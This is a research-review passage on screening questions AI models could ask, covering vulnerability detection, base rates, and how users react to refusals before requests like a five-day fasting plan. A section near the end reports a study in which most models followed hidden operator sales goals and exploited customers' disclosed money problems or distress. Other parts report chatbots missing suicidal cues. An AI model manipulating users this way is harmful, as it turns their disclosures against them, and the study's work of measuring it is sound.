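A simpler approach is to tell the model in its standing instructions, or system prompt, to ask when it is unsure. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 72 system prompts on 13 models. The prompts had eight aims, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Some were vague, some gave explicit conditions, and some also told the model what to do in uncertain cases.

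Prompts that told models to clarify raised the share of responses that were clarifying questions to 47.4%, from 32.3% with other prompts. But they did little to help models tell safe requests from unsafe ones.

To separate these effects, Gupta and Tanwisuth used signal detection theory, which splits performance into two numbers. If H is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F is the share of safe requests that it refuses, then

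- discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. In screening terms, H is the sensitivity and F is 1 minus the specificity, with unsafe requests corresponding to people who have the condition. A lower c means the model refuses more requests, both safe and unsafe, like a lower cut-off on the PHQ-9. A higher d′ means the model is better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, like a more accurate questionnaire.

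The prompts mainly changed c, which averaged 0.55 with prompts that emphasised answering and 0.30 with prompts that emphasised refusing. For a model with a roughly average d′ of 2.4, switching from the first kind of prompt to the second would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. More explicit instructions also made models refuse more, without significantly changing d′. d′ depended far more on the model than on the prompt.

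The prompts that asked for clarification had a slightly lower d′ (2.28) than those that asked for direct answers (2.46). This difference doesn't establish that asking questions makes a model less accurate, because the calculation counts every clarifying question as a failure to refuse, even if the request is unsafe and the question is a sensible first step. Nobody answered the questions, so the study also can't show whether an answer would have helped.

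The study's evidence is weakest for the newest models. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for the other ten. Only 8 of the 28 requests given to all the models were unsafe, so a single different response changes H by more than ten percentage points. The main pattern also held for the other ten models alone. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, first sorted the responses into types, and a human rater agreed with the final labels for only 69% of 105 responses from the three newest models.

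A prompt such as "ask when the user's intent is unclear" has another weakness for the fasting gate, because someone who wants to fast for five days has a clear intent, and the missing fact is about their health. A developer would have to name the subject and the question to ask.

### Simulated users who hide something

Some researchers have started to simulate people who conceal information, mostly for psychiatric interviews. *Honesty-Aware Multi-Agent Framework for High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Generation in Digital Psychiatric Intake* (2026) points out that simulated patients are usually cooperative and truthful, and generates interviews in which the patients' honesty varies by topic.

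Many simulated patients are still honest but slow to open up. *DIPSY* (2026) tests psychiatric interviews with 115 simulated patients, who gradually reveal facts from a hidden profile as the interviewer's questions touch on them. This rewards persistent questioning, but the interviewer can eventually get the truth by asking the right question. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), the simulated users treat personal information as private and, when appropriate, deflect questions or answer in general terms. This is closer to real conversations, though an assistant could still notice a deflection, while a false "no" leaves no such sign.

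A scenario in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) is the most similar to the fasting gate. The simulated patient can have any complaint while hiding or playing down suicidal thoughts or another acute psychiatric risk. Similarly, a user who asks for a fasting plan hasn't come to talk about an eating disorder.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) tested chatbots with simulated users who differed in their suicide risk and in how openly they disclosed it. Clinicians who read the conversations found the users mostly realistic, with a median rating of 4 out of 5. Their judgement of a user's risk matched the programmed level in 72% of 208 ratings and was lower in about a quarter. Some of the users they rated lower may have hidden their risk as a real person might. But the model playing them may also have failed to portray the intended risk,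 in which case the conversation lacked the signs that the chatbot was meant to detect.

A simulated conversation can look realistic to a clinician but misrepresent how people answer. *The Average Patient* (2026) criticises existing tests for judging whether a transcript seems plausible without comparing the simulated answers with real people's answers to the same questions. It cites an audit by Keough in which simulations overestimated the rate of positive depression screens in most demographic groups, compared with a US health survey.

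Even a perfect simulation couldn't show how many users would lie to get a fasting plan, because the researchers decide how often the simulated users lie. Researchers could usefully extend a test like PENGUIN by setting that rate to 20%, 50% or 80% and measuring how many vulnerable users the screening questions would still protect, but they would have to study real people to find the true rate.

### Tests with real users

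We found no published test in which an assistant used screening questions to decide how to respond to real users, who could lie. In several experiments, including the HopeBot study, real people talked to chatbots about personal matters, but nothing they wanted depended on their answers.

In *Power of Words* (2025), participants used a website that looked like ChatGPT, without knowing that the researchers were studying how chatbots draw out personal information. They asked the chatbot about their daily lives in nine sessions lasting about 50 minutes in total. Afterwards they confirmed that they had given genuine information, but the researchers had no other evidence of this, and a participant who had lied to the chatbot could easily have lied again.

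A proper test would need people whose condition the researchers already know from another source, and a response that those people want. The researchers could ask everyone the same question and tell a random half that a yes would change what they get. The difference in honest answers between the two groups would show how much that consequence affects honesty. This would be hard to do ethically with fasting plans, since the researchers couldn't let someone with anorexia get a dangerous plan by lying. They could stop the experiment before the assistant gives the plan. They could also use a milder request where a false answer does no harm, but people may be more honest when they have less to gain from lying.

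## Signs of vulnerability in the conversation and its history

A user who asks for a five-day fasting plan may already have told the assistant about an eating disorder, perhaps months earlier while looking for support. An assistant with access to that conversation doesn't have to ask. The earlier disclosure may also be more honest than an answer given now, because at the time it couldn't affect whether the user got the plan. But this method can't identify users who have never mentioned the problem.

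### What users had already told ChatGPT

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, measured how much users' earlier disclosures matter. They paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete chat histories. These contained 202,590 conversations, 15,555 of them about health.

The researchers sorted each user's conversations by date. They then used GPT-5-mini, a small model, to go through the user's messages and record lasting facts relevant to health, such as a chronic illness, low mood, family circumstances or money problems, but not one-off events. The profile for each conversation combined the notes from all earlier conversations, so it included only information that could have been available to ChatGPT by then.

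Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model rated the safety of ChatGPT's replies from 1 to 7, first without the profile and then with it, using a method adapted from Kempermann and colleagues. Each conversation received the rating of its worst reply, and a rating of 3 or less counted as high-risk.

| Country | Health conversations with earlier disclosures | High-risk without the profile | High-risk with the profile |
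|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,834 (29%) | 29% | 44% |
| Brazil | 2,772 (60%) | 26% | 43% |
| Nigeria | 566 (19%) | 38% | 52% |
| Pakistan | 485 (31%) | 37% | 51% |

In every country, the judge re-rated about one in four low-risk conversations as high-risk after seeing the profile, but only 6% to 10% of high-risk conversations as low-risk. Ratings changed most for conversations about fitness and lifestyle, where the high-risk share rose from 28–38% to 55–68%. A fasting plan would fit this group, since it looks harmless without information about the user.

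Random inconsistency in the ratings can't explain this, because it would have raised about as many scores as it lowered, whereas the profile lowered roughly three times as many as it raised. But no clinician judged the risk, and a model that has just read a list of someone's illnesses might rate any reply more cautiously, even a good one. Giving the judge a different user's profile would have shown how large this effect is. One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found a concrete fault in each, but that check can't reveal dangerous replies that the judge missed. The study also has no information on whether anyone came to harm.

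The figure of one in four covers only 5,657 of the 15,555 health conversations, or 36%. These conversations came from 427 users and were riskier than average even without the profile. In the other 64%, the user hadn't disclosed anything relevant in an earlier conversation for the assistant to use.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella write that in the high-risk cases they examined, the user had usually disclosed the relevant fact in the same conversation or an earlier one. ChatGPT may not have had access to the earlier conversations when it replied, because the data go back to December 2022, before it had memory across conversations. Longer experience with safety doesn't seem to have helped. Without the profile, the share of high-risk conversations rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 only in India and Nigeria.

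### How well models recognise a crisis

An assistant must recognise a disclosure before it can use it. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), a TIME article, reported on new research that found chatbots good at spotting distress but often poor at referring people to help. That description matches *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI study that appeared the same month.

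Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, and listed criteria for a good reply to each. Three models judged how many of these criteria the replies of 25 leading models met. The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for recognising the crisis. The best met 93.3%, and the weakest, Llama 4 Maverick, met 20.2%.

In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every recognition criterion, it missed at least one step for connecting the user with help, such as naming the right crisis service. This is a much milder failure than making no referral. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these incomplete cases and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help, although 18% offered none in the final reply. This suggests that models offered no route to help in only about 2% of the conversations where they met every recognition criterion.

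The recognition results are less reassuring than TIME's summary suggests. Across all the models, only about two-thirds of the conversations met every recognition criterion. Some of the failures may reflect disagreement about what counts as recognition, because the clinicians agreed with each other on these criteria only 75% of the time. They differed over whether a reply has to name the distress or can show understanding in other ways.

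These figures resemble the sensitivity of a screening test, but the study can't measure anything like specificity because every conversation in it contains a crisis. The results show that detection can respond to the wrong signs. One model returned an empty reply to 34.2% of the conversations in which the user became increasingly agitated, but to only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. Rein and colleagues attribute this to a safety filter.

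### Requests that don't mention distress

All of this is harder when the user doesn't say that anything is wrong. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) gave five models about 2,000 messages from public mental-health datasets. GPT-4o-mini had sorted the messages into six kinds of crisis and a "no crisis" group, which made up 60% of the messages. It also rated the five models' replies.

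For messages about self-harm, the share of harmful replies ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 nano to 17.5% for Grok 4 Fast. For suicidal thoughts, it ranged from 0.35% to 6.4%. The models were generally reliable when users disclosed a crisis openly, but did worse with indirect requests, such as a neutral question whose answer could help someone hurt themselves. The study gives examples of this weakness but no separate failure rate for indirect requests.

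In one example, a user had drafted a farewell letter and wanted a checklist of everything else to do before they were "gone". GPT-4o-mini assumed that the user was leaving a job, and suggested handing over projects and returning company property. Yet the same model had labelled the message as suicidal when asked to classify it. This is a good argument for running a separate classifier alongside the assistant, because a model answering a request may miss signs of danger that it would detect if asked to look for them.

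It is also a good reason to ask, since someone who really was leaving a job could have written the same message. Asking what the letter was for would distinguish the two cases if the user answered honestly. Without such a question, even experts have to guess. Four experts labelled 206 messages for the study, and any two agreed only about two-thirds of the time. When one labelled a message as an anxiety crisis, another labelled it as no crisis about half the time.

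Risk can also build gradually. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests by the company Mpathic, in which clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. The six leading models tested mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the signs were subtle or emerged over a long conversation.

### What OpenAI's systems look for

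ChatGPT already relies on this kind of inference. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that in September 2025 OpenAI began to route some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which follow safety guidelines more consistently. Anthropic's standing instructions to Claude on disordered eating also depend on signs in the conversation, but the model that replies has to notice them itself.

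OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Because these conversations are so rare, even an accurate detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones, as OpenAI acknowledges. The post gives no sensitivity or specificity for OpenAI's detector, so the table below uses an invented sensitivity of 90% and several possible specificities for a million weekly users, of whom 1,500 show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

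| Specificity | Correctly flagged | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 1,350 | 119,820 | 1% |
| 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 99.9% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |
| 99.99% | 1,350 | 100 | 93% |

The first row uses the ASQ's specificity in young emergency patients. A questionnaire that works well in a hospital would be nearly useless if an assistant put it to every user. A classifier that reads every conversation has to be far more specific than that questionnaire. A gate has an easier task because it screens only people who make a sensitive request, and the base rate among them is presumably much higher.

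OpenAI's 0.15% figure for suicidal planning leaves out anyone who is suicidal but gives no explicit sign of it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. That is about twice OpenAI's figure, but it is a share of conversations rather than people, and it covers a much broader category.

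OpenAI also reports that GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide. This measures the system's replies and doesn't show what share of suicidal users it notices.

Since 2026, ChatGPT can also use warning signs from earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger, written by a specially trained model. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious concern. In internal tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, the summaries improved the rate of safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases that spanned several conversations.

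The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some evidently contain mistakes. Users who give a wrong answer to a question can correct it, but they may not know that a wrong note exists. The summaries also cover only self-harm and harm to others, so if someone mentioned an eating disorder in March, there would probably be no note of it to help with their fasting request in June.

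For the most serious cases, OpenAI adds a human check. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a scheme in which adults can name someone for the company to notify if they seem to be in danger of harming themselves. When the automated system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may contact this person. Trained reviewers then assess the situation, aiming to decide within an hour, and any message they send leaves out the content of the chat. As with the two-stage PHQ procedure, the second step removes false alarms but can't recover anyone the first step missed. Users who dread such a message, as some of Knorr and Ammerman's participants dreaded a phone call, can also choose not to sign up.

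### Predicting age

OpenAI no longer relies on stated age alone. According to *Our approach to age prediction*, its model also uses how long the account has existed, when the user is usually active and how they use ChatGPT over time. These signals are harder to fake than a birth date, but they are only loosely connected to age. For example, a night-shift worker and a teenager on holiday may keep similar hours.

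Adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers can confirm their age with a selfie through an outside company, Persona. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes the image within seven days, and OpenAI stops predicting the age of anyone who has verified it.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults who were placed in the teen version. Such complaints show that the system sometimes mistakes adults for teens, but not how often. They don't show whether it also mistakes teens for adults, because a 15-year-old treated as an adult has no reason to complain. To find out how many teens the system misses, OpenAI would need a group of users whose ages it had established in some other way.

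### What New York and California require

Detection is now partly a legal duty in the United States. As Moen (2026) notes in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, state laws require a crisis protocol for companion chatbots. New York requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer them to a crisis service. California's SB 243 requires a protocol that includes such a referral when a user expresses these thoughts. From July 2027, operators in California must also report their number of referrals each year.

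Both duties depend on what the user expresses, so neither law requires a chatbot to ask. As enacted, the laws also don't limit how many suicidal users a system may miss. A company's referral count shows how often its detector reacted, but a high count could mean that the detector is sensitive or that it raises many false alarms.

### Users whom the history doesn't reveal

A question may be the only way to identify people who never tell an assistant about their condition, or who have no chat history because they are new, aren't logged in or have deleted their old chats. Someone with an eating disorder who sees her weight loss as a success is hard to identify either by asking or from her chats, although she might describe her meals in a way that a model could recognise as a sign of one. Inference then has an advantage over asking "Have you ever had an eating disorder?" because it doesn't depend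 on her accepting the label.

A history may also describe someone other than the user, because families share accounts and people ask on behalf of others. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, between 46% and 64% of health conversations, depending on the country, were about the user's own health. Some of the rest were about children or other dependants, who accounted for 11% of women's health conversations in Nigeria. An assistant that attributed a daughter's bulimia to her mother would restrict the wrong user, and it would still lack this information if the daughter used her own account.

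Differences between countries could make protection uneven. Disclosures preceded 60% of the health conversations in Brazil but only 19% in Nigeria, so a system that depends on them would have had much less information about users in Nigeria. Emotional wellbeing was the main subject of 17% of the health conversations in Brazil and 2% in Nigeria. The Nigerian users may have been less willing to discuss such matters with a chatbot, or they may have expressed distress in ways that the model classified under another heading. The participants were crowdworkers who had agreed to share their chats, so they may not be typical of either country. DistressBench can't show how well models recognise distress in other languages, because all its conversations are in English.

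Old information can mislead as well. Someone may have recovered since they last mentioned an illness, and suicidal thoughts can change within hours. Stored personal details, even harmless ones, can also make a model more willing to comply with dangerous requests, as Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*.

The most serious objection to inference is privacy. The system must read everything, including conversations unrelated to the present request, and keep what it finds, whereas a gate openly asks the user for one fact when it matters. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest profiles that stay on the user's device, expire or remain under the user's control. But if users can edit their profiles, they can delete the eating disorder before asking for the plan.

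Users may also change what they write once they realise that it can restrict later answers. What they disclose in conversation would then lose its advantage over answers to a direct question, which was that nothing depended on it. That could do more damage than a false answer at a gate, because people like the woman Chatterjee described, who told only ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, might then tell no one.

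### Using both methods

An assistant can read the history first and ask only if it finds no sign of vulnerability. Suppose that half of vulnerable users would answer a question truthfully, and that 40% have mentioned their condition before. If answering truthfully were unrelated to having mentioned the condition, the two methods together would identify 70% of vulnerable users. But people who are open in one setting are probably more open in the other, so the true figure would be lower. If everyone who had mentioned their condition would also have answered truthfully, the total would stay at 50%. Using both methods would also produce more false alarms than using either alone.

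A user's history is most useful when it contradicts their answer. Some patients at the children's hospital in Chicago denied an earlier suicide attempt, but staff knew about it from their records and assessed them anyway. An assistant could likewise notice that a user who denies ever having had an eating disorder described having one in an earlier conversation. It couldn't tell whether the user was lying, had been writing about a friend, or shared the account with somebody else, but it would have a reason to question the answer.

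How much each method would add is still unknown. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella read their users' histories but did not ask them screening questions, while the PENGUIN test supplied answers from a profile and had no histories to search. To compare the methods on the same people, researchers could ask users who donate their conversations to complete the SCOFF, and then interview them to establish who has an eating disorder. Some participants would also have to believe that answering yes would have negative consequences for them.

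## What a yes or a no should change in the assistant's response

Suppose 10,000 people ask for the five-day fasting plan, and 500 of them (5%) are vulnerable because of an eating disorder. The assistant asks everyone a question that has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% when the answer doesn't affect what the person gets. These figures are invented, but a good short questionnaire performs about this well.

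If everyone answers honestly, 400 of the 500 vulnerable users say yes. The other 100 say no because they misread the question or don't recognise their problem. Of the remaining 9,500 users, 950 say yes and 8,550 say no. A user who says no has a 1.2% chance of being vulnerable (100 of 8,650), down from 5% before answering.

But a yes costs the user the plan, so some of the 400 will say no instead:

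sensitivity at the gate = sensitivity with honest answers × share still answering truthfully

If half of the 400 still say yes, the sensitivity at the gate is 80% × 50% = 40%. If only a quarter do, it is 20%.

| Share still answering truthfully | Vulnerable users missed | Others wrongly flagged | Risk after a yes | Risk after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 950 | 29.6% | 1.2% |
| Half | 300 | 950 | 17.4% | 3.4% |
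| A quarter | 400 | 950 | 9.5% | 4.5% |

In the last row, a no lowers the risk only from 5% to 4.5%, so it provides little information. The lower two rows are plausible. Soldiers reported most problems two to four times as often when they were anonymous, which would correspond to between a quarter and a half of soldiers with a given problem admitting it under their own names.

Some of the 950 would probably change their answers too, since they also lose the plan. If half of them did, the risk after a no would be 3.2% instead of 3.4%, so the result hardly depends on them.

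### Why a yes is stronger evidence than a no

If users answer honestly, a yes multiplies the odds that a user is vulnerable by 8, and a no multiplies them by 0.22. If half of the vulnerable users who would have said yes say no instead, these likelihood ratios become 4 and 0.67. The 0.67 is close to the 0.69 that the UNSW team's studies of suicide imply for people who had expressed no suicidal thoughts.

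Better wording can't fix this because the likelihood ratio for a no is (1 − sensitivity at the gate) ÷ specificity. Specificity can't exceed 100%, so the ratio can't be lower than 1 − sensitivity. If half of vulnerable users answer no, for whatever reason, a no can at most halve the odds that a user is vulnerable, even when the question is perfectly specific.

A yes can be strong evidence even if many vulnerable users answer no. Its likelihood ratio is sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), which stays high as long as few other people say yes. With a specificity of 99%, a yes would multiply the odds that a user is vulnerable by 20 even if four in five vulnerable users answered no. People rarely have a reason to invent an eating disorder when saying yes means they won't get the plan they came for.

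Even if everyone answers honestly, about 70% of the users who say yes in this example aren't vulnerable. A yes does mean that the user's risk is well above average, which may justify a different response, but it doesn't justify assuming that the user is ill.

### When very few users are at risk

The fasting example has a fairly high base rate. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning. This still seems to be the latest published figure, and OpenAI warns that it could change materially as its methods improve. Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).

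Suppose an assistant asked 100,000 users about suicidal thoughts, 150 of whom were at risk, with the same invented sensitivity and specificity.

| Share still answering truthfully | At-risk users missed | Others wrongly flagged | Risk after a yes | Risk after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | 9,985 | 1.2% | 0.03% |
| Half | 90 | 9,985 | 0.6% | 0.10% |
| A quarter | 120 | 9,985 | 0.3% | 0.13% |

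In the middle row, 99.9% of users who answer no are not at risk, compared with 99.85% of all users. The low risk after a no therefore comes almost entirely from the low base rate. A developer could truthfully report the 99.9% figure even though the question misses 90 of the 150 at-risk users.

If everyone answers honestly, a yes still multiplies the odds by 8, but it raises the risk only to 1.2%, so 83 people are wrongly flagged for each one correctly flagged. A yes is enough to justify adding a sentence about where to find support, which does those 83 little harm, but it is a poor reason to refuse all 84 people help with something else.

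### When an answer should change the response

Whether 3.4% is an acceptable risk depends on how bad the two errors are. Count the harm of wrongly withholding the plan from one user as 1, and the expected harm of giving it to one vulnerable user as K. If p is the risk that this user is vulnerable, giving the plan does less harm than withholding it when

p × K < 1 − p, or p < 1 ÷ (1 + K)

The assistant should withhold the plan if the risk is above 9.1% when K = 10, or above 2.0% when K = 50. The next table applies this to the 10,000 people who want a fasting plan. Each number is the total harm. For example, the total for the gate with honest answers and K = 10 is 100 × 10 + 950 = 1,950.

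| K | Everyone gets the plan | Nobody gets the plan | Gate, honest answers | Gate, half still truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 9,500 | 1,150 | 1,550 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 9,500 | 1,950 | 3,950 |
| 50 | 25,000 | 9,500 | 5,950 | 15,950 |
| 200 | 100,000 | 9,500 | 20,950 | 60,950 |

For K = 2, the assistant should give everyone the plan, because even a yes leaves the risk below the limit of 33%. For K = 200, it should give nobody the plan, because even an honest no leaves the risk above the limit of 0.5%. In both cases the question is pointless, since neither answer would change the response.

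The gate is worth having at intermediate values of K, but it depends more on honest answers at some values than at others. With K = 10, the assistant would have given the plan without asking, so the question helps by identifying some users who shouldn't get it, even if half of the users who should say yes lie. With K = 50, the assistant would have withheld the plan, so the question helps only if a no is good enough evidence to release it. If users answer honestly, the gate is better than withholding the plan from everybody, but if half of those who should say yes lie, it does much more harm than withholding.

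Nobody has measured K for a fasting plan, and choosing it involves a value judgement. The calculation also assumes that the restricted response doesn't harm vulnerable users and that they can't get the plan elsewhere. If they can find one with a search engine in a minute, withholding it prevents less harm, and K is lower.

### Whether a yes leads to help

So far, a yes has only stopped the assistant from giving the user a plan. In medicine, a positive result is meant to get the person effective help, and even an accurate test is of little use if it doesn't lead to that help. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that advises American doctors on preventive care, therefore looks for evidence that people who are screened end up better off.

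The Task Force found evidence that screening for depression helps. *Screening for Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023) recommends screening all adults for depression, and the Task Force recommended the same for adolescents aged 12 to 18 a year earlier. In eight trials with 10,244 adults, screening programmes reduced the odds of depression 6 to 12 months later by about 40%. Many of these programmes also included other steps, such as giving the results to clinicians or arranging treatment, so the reduction can't be attributed to the questions alone.

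The Task Force considers the evidence insufficient to recommend for or against screening adults, adolescents or children for suicide risk. Almost no trials have compared screened and unscreened patients, and the only one in adults was far too small and short to detect an effect on suicide.

Research on partner abuse shows most clearly why follow-up matters. In 2025 the Task Force recommended screening women of reproductive age, including women who are pregnant or have recently given birth. Yet three trials that compared screening with no screening found no significant improvement in abuse or quality of life. The recommendation rests mainly on trials of support after screening, such as home visits and repeated counselling that also dealt with other problems in the women's lives. Brief counselling with a referral generally didn't help. For eating disorders, the closest match to the fasting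 example, the Task Force concluded in 2022 that the evidence was insufficient, partly because no trial had tested screening itself.

After a yes, an assistant usually offers something closer to the brief referral than to the home visits. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 US adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. About nine in ten had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis support, and nearly all of those thought it should. But people who received this suggestion more often were no more likely to report contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, where 1 means no association).

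In a survey taken at one point in time, people whose chatbot suggested a friend or relative had twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. The suggestion may not have caused the contact, because chatbots may suggest friends mainly to people who have mentioned having some. Still, the finding is a reason to try asking who the user could talk to before giving a helpline number.

Of the participants, 21.3% had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One of them had a husband with Alzheimer's disease and nobody to look after him if the participant was hospitalized. A helpline number doesn't solve that problem. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tests chatbots with users who refuse a referral. Its standards, drawn from clinical guidelines and from training for people who may meet someone in crisis, include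 naming a specific source of help and asking what would stop the user from using it.

Users at higher risk also seem to want less intervention. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six replies to a person who reports wanting to kill themselves, and scored how strongly they preferred crisis resources or a handover to a human over further conversation. The score was 1.30 for participants with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, 0.54 for those with such thoughts, and 0.07 for those with at least two signs of risk. Preferences about an imagined crisis don't show which reply keeps people safe. But if users at higher risk dislike how the assistant responds to a yes, they have another reason to say no.

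A teenager's yes may also reach their parents. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was adding notifications about eating disorders for parents who have linked their account to their child's, while limiting what these messages reveal. A parent can get a child treatment, which no chatbot can do. But teenagers who know about the notifications may keep quiet.

### Whether the question itself upsets people

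Two randomised trials have tested whether asking about suicide could put the idea into someone's head, as many people worry. In one, *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs*, Gould, Marrocco and colleagues (2005) gave 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State a survey with or without questions about suicide. The students who got the questions were no more distressed just after the survey or two days later. Of these students, 4.7% reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Among students who were depressed or had attempted suicide, those who got the questions seemed to do slightly better.

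*Impact of screening for risk of suicide* (Crawford, Thana and colleagues, 2011) studied 443 general practice patients with signs of depression. The researchers asked half about suicidal thoughts and the others about health and lifestyle. About two weeks later, the first group was no more likely to feel that life wasn't worth living. This is the small trial in adults that the Task Force relied on, and its result makes the question look both safe and ineffective.

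These results are reassuring about the wording of the questions, but in both trials the researchers had planned what to do if someone disclosed a risk, and nobody lost anything by answering. People may react quite differently to a question they must answer before the assistant will help. Someone who wants to know how much water to drink during a fast could find a question about eating disorders intrusive, and a person in recovery could feel judged by the assistant. We know little about either reaction.

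### How users react to a refusal

Researchers know more about how people react when an assistant refuses. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 US participants each rate eight prewritten replies to requests with invented motives, some harmless and some malicious.

People liked a full answer best, even when they were playing someone with a bad motive. They liked a flat refusal least, and a refusal with a reason or an offer of related information somewhat better. Among responses that held something back, they most liked what Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance, which gives general information without the details that would let someone act on it. It lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The nine models Zheng's team tested rarely answered this way.

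For a fasting plan, partial compliance could mean explaining what happens in the body, who shouldn't fast and when to stop, while leaving out the daily schedule. But the partially compliant replies in the study were deliberately vague and didn't mention that anything was missing. A user who doesn't notice the gap may fill it with guesses, which could be worse than no answer. An assistant can say what it has left out, although the study's results for openly worded refusals suggest that users would like this less. The participants were playing a role, so their ratings can't show how someone with an eating disorder would react to a refusal.

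In interviews about mental health conversations for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), one user described refusals that suggested a walk outside as ableist, because such advice ignores the realities of disabled people. The mental health professionals in the study generally supported referring people to human care, because they thought a chatbot's replies in a crisis were too unpredictable. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that a scripted refusal in the middle of a supportive conversation can itself harm a distressed user. This is plausible, but the paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often such harm occurs.

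The assistant's response matters most after a truthful yes. A user who discloses an eating disorder and immediately gets a standard refusal learns that honesty leads to rejection, and may not mention the disorder again to an assistant or anyone else.

### Assistants that exploit what users disclose

A disclosure can also be used against the person who makes it. Many companies put a chat assistant on their website and can give it instructions that customers never see. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when these instructions include a sales goal and the customer mentions a weakness.

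In one scenario, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When the researchers told it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher, "considering how tight things are right now".

They ran 540 such scenarios with 15 models. For each scenario, they recorded which option a model recommended without a company goal, then made the other option the company's goal. They also paired each message with a control that stated the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now". Comparing the two shows whether a model targets the weakness or pushes the goal on everyone.

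Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's goal, and 12 of them used the customer's distress or money problems to do it. In the nine open models, the rate of exploitation rose by 10.4 percentage points over the control when customers disclosed financial strain and by 6.7 points when they disclosed distress. For the newest Gemini model, the increases were 21.6 and 19.4 points. But GPT-6.1 Sol almost never followed the company's goal, and GPT-5.4 mini exploited customers with money problems less than those without, so developers can evidently prevent such exploitation.

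The customers in these tests were invented, and each faced a choice between two options in a single message. Two other language models labelled the replies. The customers mentioned their weaknesses without being asked, and none of the weaknesses was an illness. The result still matters for screening, because users who answer a safety question reveal a fact they might otherwise have kept to themselves. The operator of a website that sells diet products could ask the same question a careful assistant would ask and use the answer to sell.

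Users can't easily tell whether a company's goal lies behind an assistant's push. When the assistant was instructed to hide its goal, detectors trained on openly pushy replies could still recognise the exploitation, but they did little better than chance at telling whether a company's goal was behind it. A developer who wants truthful answers from users would have to limit what operators can do with those answers, and users would have to believe that the limits were real.

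### Ways to use the question

The simplest design is a gate, in which answering no unlocks the full response. This helps adults with legitimate needs. In the fasting example, 8,550 people who aren't vulnerable get their plan after a few seconds, including people whose doctor has already approved the fast. That is a large benefit if the alternative is to refuse everyone. But 300 vulnerable users also get the plan if half of those who would otherwise answer yes lie.

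Age rules often work this way. Anthropic requires everyone who opens a Claude.ai account to state that they are at least 18. If a user later mentions being younger, a classifier flags the conversation for review, and the company disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. A 16-year-old who never mentions their age may therefore keep an account that an honest one would lose. A gate makes more sense where the possible harm is moderate and users have little reason to lie.

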